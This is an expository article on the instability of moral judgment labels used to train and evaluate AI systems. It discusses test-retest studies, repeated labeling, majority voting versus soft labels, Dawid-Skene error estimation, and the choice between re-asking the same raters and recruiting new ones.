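# Repeated labeling and multi-format questions as remedies for unreliable moral labels

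## Why a single moral label is unreliable

Researchers who build AI systems that predict or make moral judgments usually write short descriptions of actions, ask people to judge them, and use the answers to train or score the systems. They generally ask each person about each action only once, but people don't always give the same answer twice. When researchers repeat a hard moral question some days later, people change their verdict between one time in seven and one time in five.

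### From an answer to a dataset

Suppose a volunteer in a park asks a woman to donate to charity, and she refuses although she has money to spare. This is a *case*, meaning a described action or choice that somebody judges morally. A *rater* is a person who judges the case for a study or dataset. The researcher chooses a *format*, which is the wording of the question together with its answer scale. "Did she do something wrong?" with yes or no is one format, and "How wrong was this, from 1 to 7?" is another. A *label* is one rater's recorded answer to one question about one case.

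A moral dataset is a table of N such cases with K labels each. If K is 1 and the only rater answered "wrong", the table lists the refusal as "wrong", and a model trained on the table gets the same signal from this case as from one that nobody disputes. If K is 5 and three raters answered "wrong", the researcher can take the *majority vote*, which keeps only the most frequent answer, or store a *soft label*, which keeps the proportions (here 60% "wrong").

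Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, describes a friend who gives $50 to a charity collector and explains that he has a moral duty to donate. A week later, the friend turns another collector away and says he has no such duty. Rehren argues that most people would find this puzzling because they expect moral views to stay the same. In a dataset with one label per case, nobody would notice the change, and the label would depend on the week in which the researcher asked.

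### Three things a label might measure

Whether the friend's second answer makes his first one a mistake depends on the *target*, which is what the researcher wants the label to measure.

Suppose a hospital wants a decision aid that chooses as one particular doctor would on reflection. Any answer she gives that departs from her settled view is an error, other doctors' answers are irrelevant, and the natural remedy is to ask her again. A pollster wants the spread of views in a population. If 60% of people think the woman in the park did wrong and 40% do not, a perfect label records that split, so the pollster should ask more people and keep the proportions. A majority vote would discard the split. Test designers often want a verdict that they assume to be right, whoever answers. Every departure from it is then an error, and it makes sense to collect several labels and take a majority vote,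 provided that raters are right more often than not.

*Label quality*, written p, is the probability that a single label matches the target verdict, so it is undefined until someone chooses the target. It is easy to confuse with two other quantities. *Stability* is how often one rater gives the same answer to the same case on different occasions. *Agreement between raters* is how often different raters give the same answer to the same case. Each rater in a group can be perfectly stable and still disagree with the others.

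### The same dilemmas, three weeks running

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, measured how stable people's judgments were on six sacrificial dilemmas, in which an agent can cause one person's death to save five others. In one, a visitor can push a switch to divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers into a room with one. Raters answered on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it", with "Neither" at the midpoint. They judged the same stories in three waves, 6 to 8 days apart, with the characters' names changed between waves so that fewer raters would recognise the stories. Each wave included an attention check that told raters to pick a particular answer, and the researchers dropped everyone who failed it. Of 461 recruits, 288 remained for the comparison of the first two waves and 241 for the third.

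The correlation between first and second ratings averaged 0.66, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It ranged from 0.55 for the gas story to 0.74 for a story about smothering a crying baby to hide from soldiers. Psychometricians often accept 0.70 as adequate. But correlation is a poor guide for someone building a dataset, because it does not show how many verdicts changed.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that 49% of ratings moved by at least a point between the first two waves. About half of those only became stronger or weaker on the same side, and the rest changed the verdict. In 14% of all judgments the rater crossed the midpoint from "should" to "should not" or back. Another 5% moved from a verdict to "Neither", and 6% moved from "Neither" to a verdict. The midpoint crossings were large, averaging 3.56 points out of a possible six, and they were widespread, since 54% of raters made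 at least one in their six judgments.

These far-fetched dilemmas do not produce unusually unstable answers. Rehren's thesis, which analyses the same experiment, compares them with existing data from 127 people who had rated general moral statements, such as whether it is wrong that rich children inherit a lot of money. Depending on the topic, 13 to 20% of those ratings reversed over two and a half years, and 10 to 15% over the following year. This is about as many reversals as the dilemmas showed after a week. The comparison is loose because the statements and the people differed, but slow changes of conviction should have caused more reversals over the longer gap.

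The third wave tested whether people had changed their minds for reasons, in which case their new verdicts should last. Raters who had revised a verdict between waves one and two had higher odds of revising it again between waves two and three, by a factor of 4.94, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that the changes generally did not persist. Two other findings also suggest that reasoning does not explain most of the revisions. Raters who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking were no more likely to revise, and raters who reported having changed their mind after thought or discussion accounted for only 19% of the revisions between the first two waves.

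An odds ratio does not give the share of people who went back, however, and that share matters for anyone deciding whether to ask twice. A rough calculation is possible. About 12% of judgments reversed between the second and third waves. Combined with an odds ratio of 4.94, or with the 7.61 that Rehren's thesis gives for its own version of the model, this implies that between three and four in ten of the earlier reversals flipped back. (The odds ratios come from models that adjust for person and dilemma, so this is only approximate.)

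A rater who has no lasting changes of view and says "should" with a fixed probability q on each occasion would reverse with probability 2q(1−q). She would reverse and then return with probability q(1−q)q + (1−q)q(1−q) = q(1−q). So half of her reversals would flip back, whatever q is, and slightly fewer once "Neither" is an option. If every reversal were a considered change of mind, hardly any would flip back. The observed rate of three or four in ten is closer to half than to zero, so most of the instability looks like variation from one occasion to the next, along with some real and lasting changes.

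### Kidney patients over ten sessions

In sacrificial dilemmas, people decide whether to act at all. Raters in AI projects more often choose between two options. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this format in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* with a decision hospitals face, which of two patients should get the only available kidney.

Each rater judged 60 pairs of fictional patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Study One described the patients by decades of life gained from the transplant, child dependents, drinks per day before diagnosis and past serious crimes. Study Two used years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. Six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice in Study Two. To keep raters from recognising these pairs, the researchers swapped left and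 right at random and reordered the features. They chose three of the six to be easy and three to divide people.

Boerstler and colleagues discarded every session in which a rater failed an attention check, which featured a patient whose life the transplant would shorten by years. They also discarded every rater with fewer than 300 of the 600 answers. This left small samples, with 19 of 30 recruits in Study One and 52 of 82 in Study Two. People who complete ten sessions of the same task may be more careful than most, or more bored, so it is hard to know in which direction the dropouts bias the results.

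A rater's stability on a pair is the percentage of the times she saw it that she made her more frequent choice. Someone who picks the same patient 8 times out of 10 scores 80%, and the minimum is 50%.

| Repeated pairs | Answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Study One, three easy pairs | 99% or more | about 99% |
| Study One, hard pair 1 | 92.0% | 95.3% |
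| Study One, hard pair 2 | 92.1% | 93.9% |
| Study One, hard pair 3 | 59.0% | 89.7% |
| Study Two, three easy pairs | 99% or more | 99% or more |
| Study Two, hard pair 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Study Two, hard pair 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Study Two, hard pair 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

Raters mostly agreed on two of the "hard" pairs in Study One, and their individual answers on those pairs were also fairly stable. On the pairs that did split opinion, individual raters' stability ranged from 100% down to 50%, the level expected from random choice. Only 5 of the 52 raters in Study Two gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

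These percentages are not directly comparable with the 14% of revised verdicts in the dilemmas. A rater who picks her usual patient with probability s gives different answers on two occasions with probability 2s(1−s). For hard pair 2 in Study Two, this gives about 19% after allowing for the spread between raters that Boerstler and colleagues report. The accuracy of one recorded answer to that pair depends on what it is meant to estimate. It would match the rater's own usual choice about 86% of the time, but the most popular choice in the whole sample only 53% of the time.

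Boerstler and colleagues then looked for causes of the instability. The data do not support haste as a cause. Removing answers given in under nine seconds did not raise average stability in Study Two, which was 93.1% with them and 92.1% without them. On hard pairs, answers that departed from a rater's usual choice took longer, for example 13.7 seconds versus 9.1 on hard pair 2. The number of features on which the patients differed did not explain much either, since the patients in one of the easy pairs differed on all five.

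What did track instability was how close the call was for that particular rater. The researchers estimated a weight β for each feature from each rater's choices, using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing patient A over patient B equal the weighted sum of the feature differences:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = Σ β_j (a_j − b_j)

Here a_j and b_j are the two patients' values on feature j. The absolute value of that sum measures how far apart the two patients are by the rater's own priorities. On the hard pairs in Study Two, raters with a larger gap were more stable (rank correlation 0.54). This result is somewhat circular, because the weights came from all of a rater's answers, including those to the repeated pairs. In a follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) estimated the weights from only the other pairs and again found lower stability when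 the gap was smaller, so the link probably holds.

This is a problem for anyone training a model on such answers. Close calls are the most informative about a rater's priorities because they show where she switches from one choice to the other, but they are also where her answers are least reliable. Boerstler and colleagues add that a rater who flips on a close call may be indifferent. Her settled view would then be "no preference", which a forced-choice question cannot record.

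### Does the rater's rule change, or only the answers?

Six repeated pairs provide limited evidence, so the researchers also used the other answers. They fitted a separate model to each rater's choices in each session, used every model to predict the choice for all possible pairs of patients, and measured how often two models of the same rater gave the same prediction. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the average agreement was 80.9% in Study One and 79.6% in Study Two.

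Those numbers look low partly because 60 answers are too few to determine anyone's rule. To measure how much of the shortfall this caused, Boerstler and colleagues simulated a perfectly consistent rater. In Study Two, this rater gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, breaking ties by the number of elderly dependents, then by years of life gained, and so on down a fixed list. The same procedure gave 88.3% and 88.6% for the simulated answers. A perfectly consistent rater would therefore still appear to disagree with herself on more than a tenth of pairs, so inconsistency in the real raters can explain only the remaining gap of seven to nine points.

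Boerstler and colleagues take the gap as evidence that people change their decision rule between sessions, but it could also come from raters who have fixed priorities and waver on close calls. Their answers would differ slightly from session to session, and that alone would make each session's model different. The baseline rater never wavers, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

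They also found it surprising that models of two different people gave the same prediction on 75.2% and 73.4% of pairs, only about six points less often than models of the same person. But each between-person model learned from all of a rater's sessions, while each within-person model learned from only one, which lowers within-person agreement. People probably agree with themselves more than the six-point gap suggests.

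Keswani and colleagues repeated the kidney design with a much larger group, 404 raters who completed at least three of five sessions. On average, these raters departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, so the earlier figures were not peculiar to that study's 52 raters. The researchers also trained a small neural network on each person's choices and tested it on choices they had held back. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable raters than for the most stable ones. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because the held-back answers also vary, and no model can predict random variation. Keswani and colleagues also point out that a change may be legitimate. If a rater has changed her mind after thinking the matter through, her later answer should replace the earlier one, and averaging the two would misrepresent her.

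### Occasion, person and format

The variation in moral labels comes from the occasion, the person and the format. A rating on a numerical scale makes the bookkeeping easy. Suppose R raters each judge a case in F formats, T times per format, and the researcher averages everything. If the three kinds of variation are independent and simply add up, the variance of that average is

σ²(person)/R + σ²(format)/F + σ²(occasion)/(R·F·T)

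Asking the same person again raises T and shrinks only the last term. This is the right remedy for the wavering that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong and Boerstler and colleagues measured when the target is one person's settled view. Repeating a case without notice can also reveal inattention, because a rater who contradicts herself even on easy cases is probably not reading them.

Recruiting more raters averages out differences between people, which is what a researcher wants when looking for a verdict assumed to be correct. If the researcher wants to measure the spread of views, those differences are the result, and extra raters only make the estimate more precise. They don't correct the error in that estimate caused by people answering inconsistently. If 80% of people favour patient A on reflection and everyone departs from their usual choice 14% of the time, a one-shot survey will find about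 72% for A (0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.14), however many people answer it.

Format is the easiest of the three to overlook, because its effect cannot be seen in a dataset that uses one question throughout. Any effect of the wording or scale is present in every label, so adding raters or occasions does not reduce it. Reducing it requires asking about the same case in another format.

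## Collecting labels from several raters

Much of what researchers know about the value of extra labels comes from questions that are easier than moral ones. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) considers tasks such as deciding whether two web pages describe the same product or whether a photograph shows a storefront. Online marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk had made these labels cheap, but labelers often made mistakes. The paper examines when it is better to buy another label for an old case than to buy a new case, which cases should get the extra labels, and how to combine the labels. *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues, 2010) extends the study, partly by comparing majority votes with soft labels.

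Both studies begin with the same simplified model. Each question has two possible answers, one of which is true. Each rater gives the true answer with a fixed probability p on every case. Raters err independently, so one rater's mistake on a case does not make another's more likely. Because the model assumes a right answer, it fits the case of a storefront better than that of the woman who refused to donate.

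### What a majority vote gains

Suppose anyway that there is a right verdict on the woman, and that three raters each have a 0.7 chance of giving it. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

The same counting works for any odd number of raters K. If Q is the probability that the majority vote is right, then

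Q = Σ C(K, i) · p^(K−i) · (1−p)^i, summed over i = 0, 1, …, (K−1)/2

Here i is the number of mistaken raters, and C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i raters from K. The sum stops at (K−1)/2 because with any more mistakes the wrong answer has the majority. An odd K rules out ties.

| Quality of one label (p) | 3 raters | 5 raters | 11 raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
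| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |

Extra raters help most at the intermediate values of p in the table. At p = 0.9, a majority of three raters is nearly always right, and Sheng and colleagues point out that going from three to eleven adds little. At p = 0.6, each additional rater adds so little information that a majority needs about 65 raters to be right 95% of the time. At p = 0.5, the raters are guessing, so a majority vote is no better than a guess. Below 0.5, a majority is less accurate than a single rater.

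### When one good rater beats the vote

Real raters differ in quality. Sheng and colleagues work out the case of three raters with qualities p − d, p and p + d, for whom the majority vote is right with probability

Q = −2p³ + 2pd² + 3p² − d²

If three raters make independent errors and are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 78.8% of the time, so the best rater alone would do better. If they are right 65%, 70% and 75% of the time, the vote is right 78.5% of the time, which is better than any of them alone.

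There is a simple way to see where the line falls. The vote differs from the best rater's answer only when the other two both contradict her. That helps if they are right and she is wrong, and it hurts if she is right and they are wrong. Call her quality p₃ and theirs p₁ and p₂. The vote is better when p₁p₂(1−p₃) is greater than (1−p₁)(1−p₂)p₃, or equivalently when

p₁/(1−p₁) × p₂/(1−p₂) > p₃/(1−p₃)

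A plain vote of three beats the best rater alone only if the product of the two weaker raters' odds exceeds the best rater's odds. This holds when d is below about 0.09 for a middle quality of 0.7, and below about 0.05 for a middle quality of 0.6. So fairly modest differences between raters make a plain vote a poor choice, if someone knows who the best rater is.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

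Moral datasets have no list of true answers, so a researcher can't find the best raters in the usual way, by checking their answers against the truth. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced the same problem with patient records. Several doctors had taken a patient's history, their notes disagreed, and nobody knew the patient's "true" response. Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates from the pattern of answers alone.

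Each rater's accuracy can be estimated from how often the raters agree. Suppose Ann and Ben give the same answer on 74% of cases, Ann and Cal on 58%, and Ben and Cal on 56%. Suppose also that the raters are independent and that each is equally accurate on both kinds of case. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so Ann and Ben agree with probability p_A·p_B + (1−p_A)(1−p_B). Writing e for 2p − 1, this rearranges to e_A·e_B = 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48. In the same way, e_A·e_C = 0.16 and e_B·e_C = 0.12. Solving these three equations shows that Ann is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cal 60%.

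However, qualities of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates. The researcher cannot tell from the answers whether the raters are mostly better than chance, and so has to assume it.

With many raters, and with each of them judging only some of the cases, nobody solves such equations by hand. The Dawid-Skene method uses an iterative procedure, expectation-maximization (EM), which *SkillAggregation* (2024), a paper on combining judgments without reference answers, lays out for yes/no labels. In terms of moral cases, the steps are as follows:

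1. Guess each rater's error rates, for example by assuming that everyone is right 70% of the time. Each rater gets two rates, one for how often she misses a wrong act and one for how often she condemns an acceptable one.
2. For each case, use these rates and the raters' answers to calculate the probability that the true verdict is "wrong".
3. Treat these probabilities as the truth and recalculate everyone's error rates. If a rater answered "not wrong" on a case that has a 90% probability of being wrong, this counts as nine-tenths of a mistake.
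4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers barely change, then give each case its more probable verdict.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example of step 2 in which the calculation overturns the majority. Translated into moral verdicts, 20% of the acts in the dataset are truly wrong. Rater 1 condemns 75% of the wrong acts but also 40% of the acceptable ones. Rater 2 condemns 65% and 30%, and rater 3 condemns 90% and 20%. On one case, raters 1 and 2 answer "wrong" and rater 3 answers "not wrong". The two explanations of these answers have the following weights:

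- The act is wrong: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- The act is not wrong: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

Dividing each by their sum gives an 11% probability that the act is wrong, although two of three raters said so. The probability is low partly because few of the acts are wrong. But even if half of them were, it would be only 34%, because rater 3 rarely labels a wrong act acceptable and the other two label many acceptable acts wrong.

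Passonneau and Carpenter also explain why careless raters do little harm here. If someone answers "wrong" 90% of the time, whatever the case, her "wrong" multiplies both weights by 0.9 and so has no effect. A harsh rater is still useful, because her rare "not wrong" is strong evidence. A majority vote counts both raters the same as everyone else.

Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to the meanings of 45 ambiguous words in context, with up to 25 online raters per sentence. Most of the resulting labels had a high estimated certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the data cost less than half as much as the trained annotators' work. But this certainty is the model's estimate, and it is only as reliable as the assumptions that each word in context has one true meaning and that raters make mistakes independently. In *To Aggregate or Not?*, Wei, Zhu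 and colleagues (2022) added simulated errors to photograph labels whose true answers were known, and found that EM often produced fewer wrong labels than majority voting.

EM finds a solution that small adjustments cannot improve, but *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality* (2018) notes that this is not always the best one overall. A different first guess may therefore produce different verdicts. The full method also needs a lot of data. With L possible answers, it estimates L(L−1) numbers per rater, and *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that this often leads to overfitting on small datasets. The method estimates two numbers per rater for yes/no answers but 42 for a seven-point scale, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's raters gave only six answers per wave. A simpler version with one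 number per rater is safer in such a study.

### Majority votes against soft labels

Soft labels keep the difference between a 3–2 split and a 5–0 split, so one might expect a model trained on them to do better than one trained on majority votes. Ipeirotis and colleagues tested this by simulation on eight standard datasets with known answers, covering subjects such as poisonous mushrooms, spam and thyroid disease. They hid the true labels and generated new ones that were correct with probability p. They trained decision trees on 70% of each dataset and scored them on the true labels of the rest, averaging over 50 random splits. For soft labels, they entered each case once for each distinct answer it had received, weighted by that answer's share of the labels. A case with a 3–2 majority for "wrong" therefore appears in the training data twice, as "wrong" with weight 0.6 and as "not wrong"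 with weight 0.4.

Ipeirotis and colleagues found that with five labels per case and p = 0.6, soft labels beat majority votes on all eight datasets, by varying margins. They saw no advantage at p = 0.8. Soft labels also did not reliably help when the researchers chose doubtful cases for relabeling instead of giving every case the same number of labels.

Why would the advantage disappear? Ipeirotis and colleagues suggest that the additional information is superfluous when raters are good. A short calculation supports this and adds a second reason. If both verdicts are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the majority is right after five answers depends on the split and on p:

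| Split | Weight of the majority answer in the soft label | Chance the majority is right, p = 0.6 | Chance the majority is right, p = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3–2 | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 4–1 | 80% | 77% | 98% |
| 5–0 | 100% | 88% | 99.9% |

At p = 0.6, the proportions happen to be close to the actual probabilities. The most common result is a 3–2 split, which occurs in 58% of cases, so a majority vote often records a nearly 50/50 verdict as fact. At p = 0.8, only 26% of cases split 3–2, and the proportions make the verdicts look more doubtful than they are.

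*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) reaches a compatible conclusion by theory. In its model, every rater applies the same weights to the features of a case and makes random errors, most often on close calls. If the researcher's formula for those errors is right and each case has K labels, the variance of the estimated rule shrinks in proportion to 1/K when training uses every label, but only 1/√K when it uses majority votes. Ignoring constants, sixteen labels per case would reduce the variance to roughly a sixteenth with every label and a quarter with majority votes.

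Training on majority votes also makes a model overconfident. If 60% of raters would call an act wrong, a majority of eleven will call it wrong 75% of the time, and the model learns 75% instead of 60%. But Cheng and colleagues find that if the assumed formula for rater errors is wrong, training on every label stops benefiting from a larger K, while majority votes keep their slower improvement. This is an argument for voting on moral labels, since nobody knows the right formula for moral judgments. It doesn't extend to raters with different moral priorities, because the analysis assumes that all raters share one underlying rule.

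Wei and colleagues compared worst-case bounds on a classifier's error and then ran experiments. They likewise favour keeping labels separate when the labels are noisy or there are few per case.

With few labels, however, the proportions are rough. Three raters can produce only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) reports experiments on photographs that many people had labeled. With only a few labels per photograph, training on individual answers, for example one drawn at random in each pass through the data, worked better than training on the proportions. With all the labels, the two methods did equally well. So a researcher with three labels per case should store the individual answers, from which she can calculate a soft label or a majority vote later.

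In *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) built soft labels from real annotators' disagreements, confidence and second-choice answers. The resulting classifiers were more accurate and better calibrated (their stated probabilities were closer to the actual frequencies), even on a test set with a single label per case. But Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, reports that training directly on unaggregated labels had shown more promise for images than for language, with little evidence on either. The simulation by Ipeirotis and colleagues is also weak evidence for moral datasets, because every case in it had one true answer and every disagreement was an error.

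### Where moral cases break the assumptions

Ipeirotis and colleagues expect real raters to make correlated errors rather than independent ones, and Passonneau and Carpenter describe a corpus in which annotators tended to overlook the same hard-to-spot names. People rating moral questions have further reasons to make the same mistakes. They may share a country, a religion or the age group typical of their platform, and they all read the same description, which may contain a vivid detail irrelevant to the verdict.

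Suppose such details mislead every rater in a fifth of the cases, and each rater is right 87.5% of the time in the rest. Overall p is 0.7, for which the table gives 0.92 with eleven raters. In this case, eleven raters would get 0.80, and a thousand would do no better.

The Dawid-Skene method can make this worse. Suppose three raters are each right 70% of the time, but Ann and Ben grew up in the same community and always give the same answer. Cal judges independently, so he agrees with each of them 58% of the time. The equations from the earlier example now estimate Ann's and Ben's accuracy at 100% and Cal's at 58%, because they count agreement that comes from a shared upbringing as evidence of accuracy. Cal's dissent then has no effect on the final label.

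Sheng and colleagues also assume that p is the same for every case. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, raters were nearly unanimous on the easy pairs but split 53 to 47 on one hard pair. If a dataset were half of each kind, and the most popular choice counted as correct, the average p would be 0.76. The formula would then put the accuracy of a majority vote of five raters at 0.91, when it would really be 0.78. Extra labels add almost nothing on the easy cases and improve accuracy very slowly on the hard ones. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) argue in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* that the Dawid-Skene model fails to capture how ratings are distributed, and they add measures of each case's difficulty to it. This should give more accurate estimates of certainty, though it does not make hard cases easier to judge.

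p can also fall below 0.5 on a particular case. Suppose the target is the verdict people would reach after careful thought, and the description is of something disgusting that harms nobody. If 60% of raters answer "wrong" at once but would take it back on reflection, p is 0.4. A majority vote then gives the target verdict 35% of the time with three raters and 25% with eleven. Adding raters makes the result worse because the problem lies in their first reactions. The researcher could not detect this from the votes, which would look the same as those for a case where p is 0.6 and the act really is wrong.

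The last difficulty arises even if no rater makes a mistake. Suppose 55% of a population think the woman in the park did wrong and 45% do not. With eleven raters, the majority says "wrong" 63% of the time, so two research teams who each recruit eleven people would disagree almost half the time. With 1,001 raters, the majority says "wrong" more than 99.9% of the time. Any team that repeats the study will almost certainly get the same verdict, although opinion is almost evenly divided. Ipeirotis and colleagues mention such questions, such as whether a racy gossip website belongs in an "adult-only" category, but leave them for later work. Plank objects to aggregation because it allows only one answer when several may be plausible.

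Soft labels solve this for the 55/45 split. A researcher could also score a model by how close its predicted proportions are to the human ones, and Plank surveys some measures that do this. The sample must be large enough, since five raters from this population would show a majority for "not wrong" 41% of the time.

Soft labels don't help when raters share a bias. If a misleading detail in the description sways every rater, the soft label puts 100% on the wrong verdict. If it sways only some, the proportions shift, but readers can't tell why from the proportions alone. Recruiting raters from other backgrounds could expose a bias that comes from who the raters are, but a bias that comes from the description would remain.

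Plank also distinguishes plausible differences of opinion from errors such as slips of attention, but a soft label includes both. A 55/45 split could come from a population with two firm camps, or from one in which everyone is nearly undecided and might answer differently next week. If each rater answers only once, the two populations produce the same data.

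## Asking the same rater again

A second answer from each rater would show whether the 55/45 split comes from two firm camps or from a population that is nearly undecided. People in firm camps would mostly give the same answer a week later, while about half of the nearly undecided people would answer differently. But a second answer costs money that could pay for a new rater, so researchers need to know what they can learn from each.

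### A repeat or a new rater

Suppose n raters each answer m times about one case, always in the same format. The earlier variance formula then loses its format term, and the expected squared error of the raters' average, measured against the population's average view, is

error variance = (σ²(person) + σ²(occasion)/m) / n

If both variances equal 1, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Labels bought | Error variance |
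| --- | --- | --- |
| One rater, asked once | 1 | 2.0 |
| One rater, asked twice | 2 | 1.5 |
| Two raters, asked once | 2 | 1.0 |
| One rater, asked four times | 4 | 1.25 |
| Two raters, asked twice | 4 | 0.75 |
| Four raters, asked once | 4 | 0.5 |

Asking one rater repeatedly never brings the error variance below 1.0, which two raters reach with one answer each. For a fixed total of L labels, with m answers per rater, the error variance is (m·σ²(person) + σ²(occasion))/L, which grows with m. So if a repeat costs as much as an answer from someone new, asking new raters always gives a lower error variance, unless people do not differ at all.

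Recruiting costs can make it worthwhile to ask the same rater again. If finding and instructing a rater costs as much as r answers, the best number of answers per rater is close to √(r·σ²(occasion)/σ²(person)). With equal variances, a second answer is worth paying for only if r exceeds 2. When a rater judges 60 cases, her recruiting cost is spread over all of them, so r for any one case is usually far below 2. It might exceed 2 for scarce experts who judge only a few cases each.

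Neither repeated labeling nor multi-format questions help with errors that all raters share. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labeling error into parts, including one for the case being labeled. According to the paper, even skilled and attentive annotators may make mistakes when the material is ambiguous.

For real yes/no judgments, both variances can be calculated from how often answers contradict each other. The mean squared difference between two independent answers with variance V is 2V. If the answers are coded 0 and 1, the squared difference is 1 when they contradict each other and 0 otherwise. The occasion variance is therefore half the rate at which raters contradict themselves, and the sum of the two variances is half the rate at which different raters contradict each other.

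One of the hard kidney pairs from the stability studies shows both how often people repeat their own moral choice and how often they match each other's. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) measured both rates for judgments of offensiveness, which are close to moral judgments. They asked 16 online workers to label 50 texts as offensive or not, and again two weeks later. They had picked texts on which earlier annotators disagreed. The workers repeated their own answer 74.4% of the time and matched each other's 68.3% of the time.

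| | Raters contradict themselves | Raters contradict each other | Error variance, one answer | Same rater, two answers | Two raters, one answer each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kidney pair (53/47 split) | 19% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Offensive texts | 26% | 32% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

On the kidney pair, asking the same rater again removes about a fifth of the error variance, while asking a new rater removes half. On the offensive texts, a repeat removes 40%, nearly as much as a new rater, because these workers contradicted themselves almost as often as they contradicted each other. That estimate is rough because it comes from 16 workers, and Abercrombie and colleagues note that inattention may explain some of the inconsistency. Still, the advantage of new raters clearly varies with the kind of question.

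### When the target calls for repeats

All of this assumes that the researcher wants the population's average answer. A verdict with an assumed right answer leads to the same choice.

If the researcher instead wants to know how many people hold each settled view, second answers from some of the raters are enough to correct a one-shot survey. In the earlier example, 71.6% of raters choose patient A in such a survey, although 80% favour A on reflection. Raters who were asked twice would contradict themselves 24% of the time. Solving 2w(1−w) = 0.24 gives a wavering rate w of 0.14, and the settled share is then (0.716 − 0.14)/(1 − 0.28) = 0.80. The correction assumes that everyone wavers equally. The kidney raters did not, so a careful researcher would want more than two answers from at least some people.

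Repeats are essential if the target is one person's view, such as that of a doctor whose judgment the hospital wants to copy. Suppose the variance between raters and the variance between occasions are both 1. As an estimate of the doctor's settled view, the average of her answers has an error variance of 1.0 after one answer, 0.5 after two and 0.25 after four. A colleague's single answer has an error variance of 3, because it includes the colleague's departure from the average rater, the doctor's own departure and the variation between occasions. For a choice between two patients, if the doctor makes her usual choice 86% of the time, the majority of three answers will match it 95% of the time, and the majority of five will match it 98% of the time. If she is indifferent, no number of repeats will produce a verdict, but they will reveal her indifference.

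A cheaper method is to pull the rater's single answer towards the group's average. If raters' settled views and the occasion noise both have variance 1, moving every answer halfway gives an average squared error of 0.5 across raters, as good as collecting a second answer from each. But this only reduces the occasion noise, and it distorts unusual views. For anyone whose settled view is more than about 1.7 standard deviations from the average, it does worse than leaving the answer alone. It is therefore a poor choice for a project meant to represent individuals.

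### Averaging one person's guesses

Psychologists have tested directly whether people gain by averaging with themselves. Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people eight questions of general knowledge, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. One group then had to make a second, different guess at once, without warning. Another group made theirs three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with Belgian psychology students, after registering their analysis plan in advance. Both studies scored each guess by its mean squared error, in squared percentage points:

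| Study and timing of second guess | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vul and Pashler, at once | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks later | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues, at once | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks later | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 |

Part of this result follows from arithmetic. The squared error of an average always equals the mean of the two squared errors minus a quarter of the squared gap between the guesses, so averaging must beat a guess picked at random from the two. The studies also found that averaging beat the first guess, which was the better one in all four groups. The gain was 8% in both studies when people guessed again immediately. After three weeks it was 18% in the original and 10% in the replication.

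Steegen and colleagues describe the evidence that waiting helped as mixed. In the original study, the delay significantly increased the gain over the first guess but not over the second, and in the replication the reverse was true. The same arithmetic also gives the typical (root mean square) gap between a person's two guesses, which doesn't depend on which guess serves as the baseline. In the original study, the gap was about 19 points when the second guess came immediately and 23 when it came three weeks later. In the replication, it was about 16 and 19. The guesses were further apart after a delay in both studies, so averaging could cancel more error. However, the immediate and delayed groups consisted of different people, so this isn't proof.

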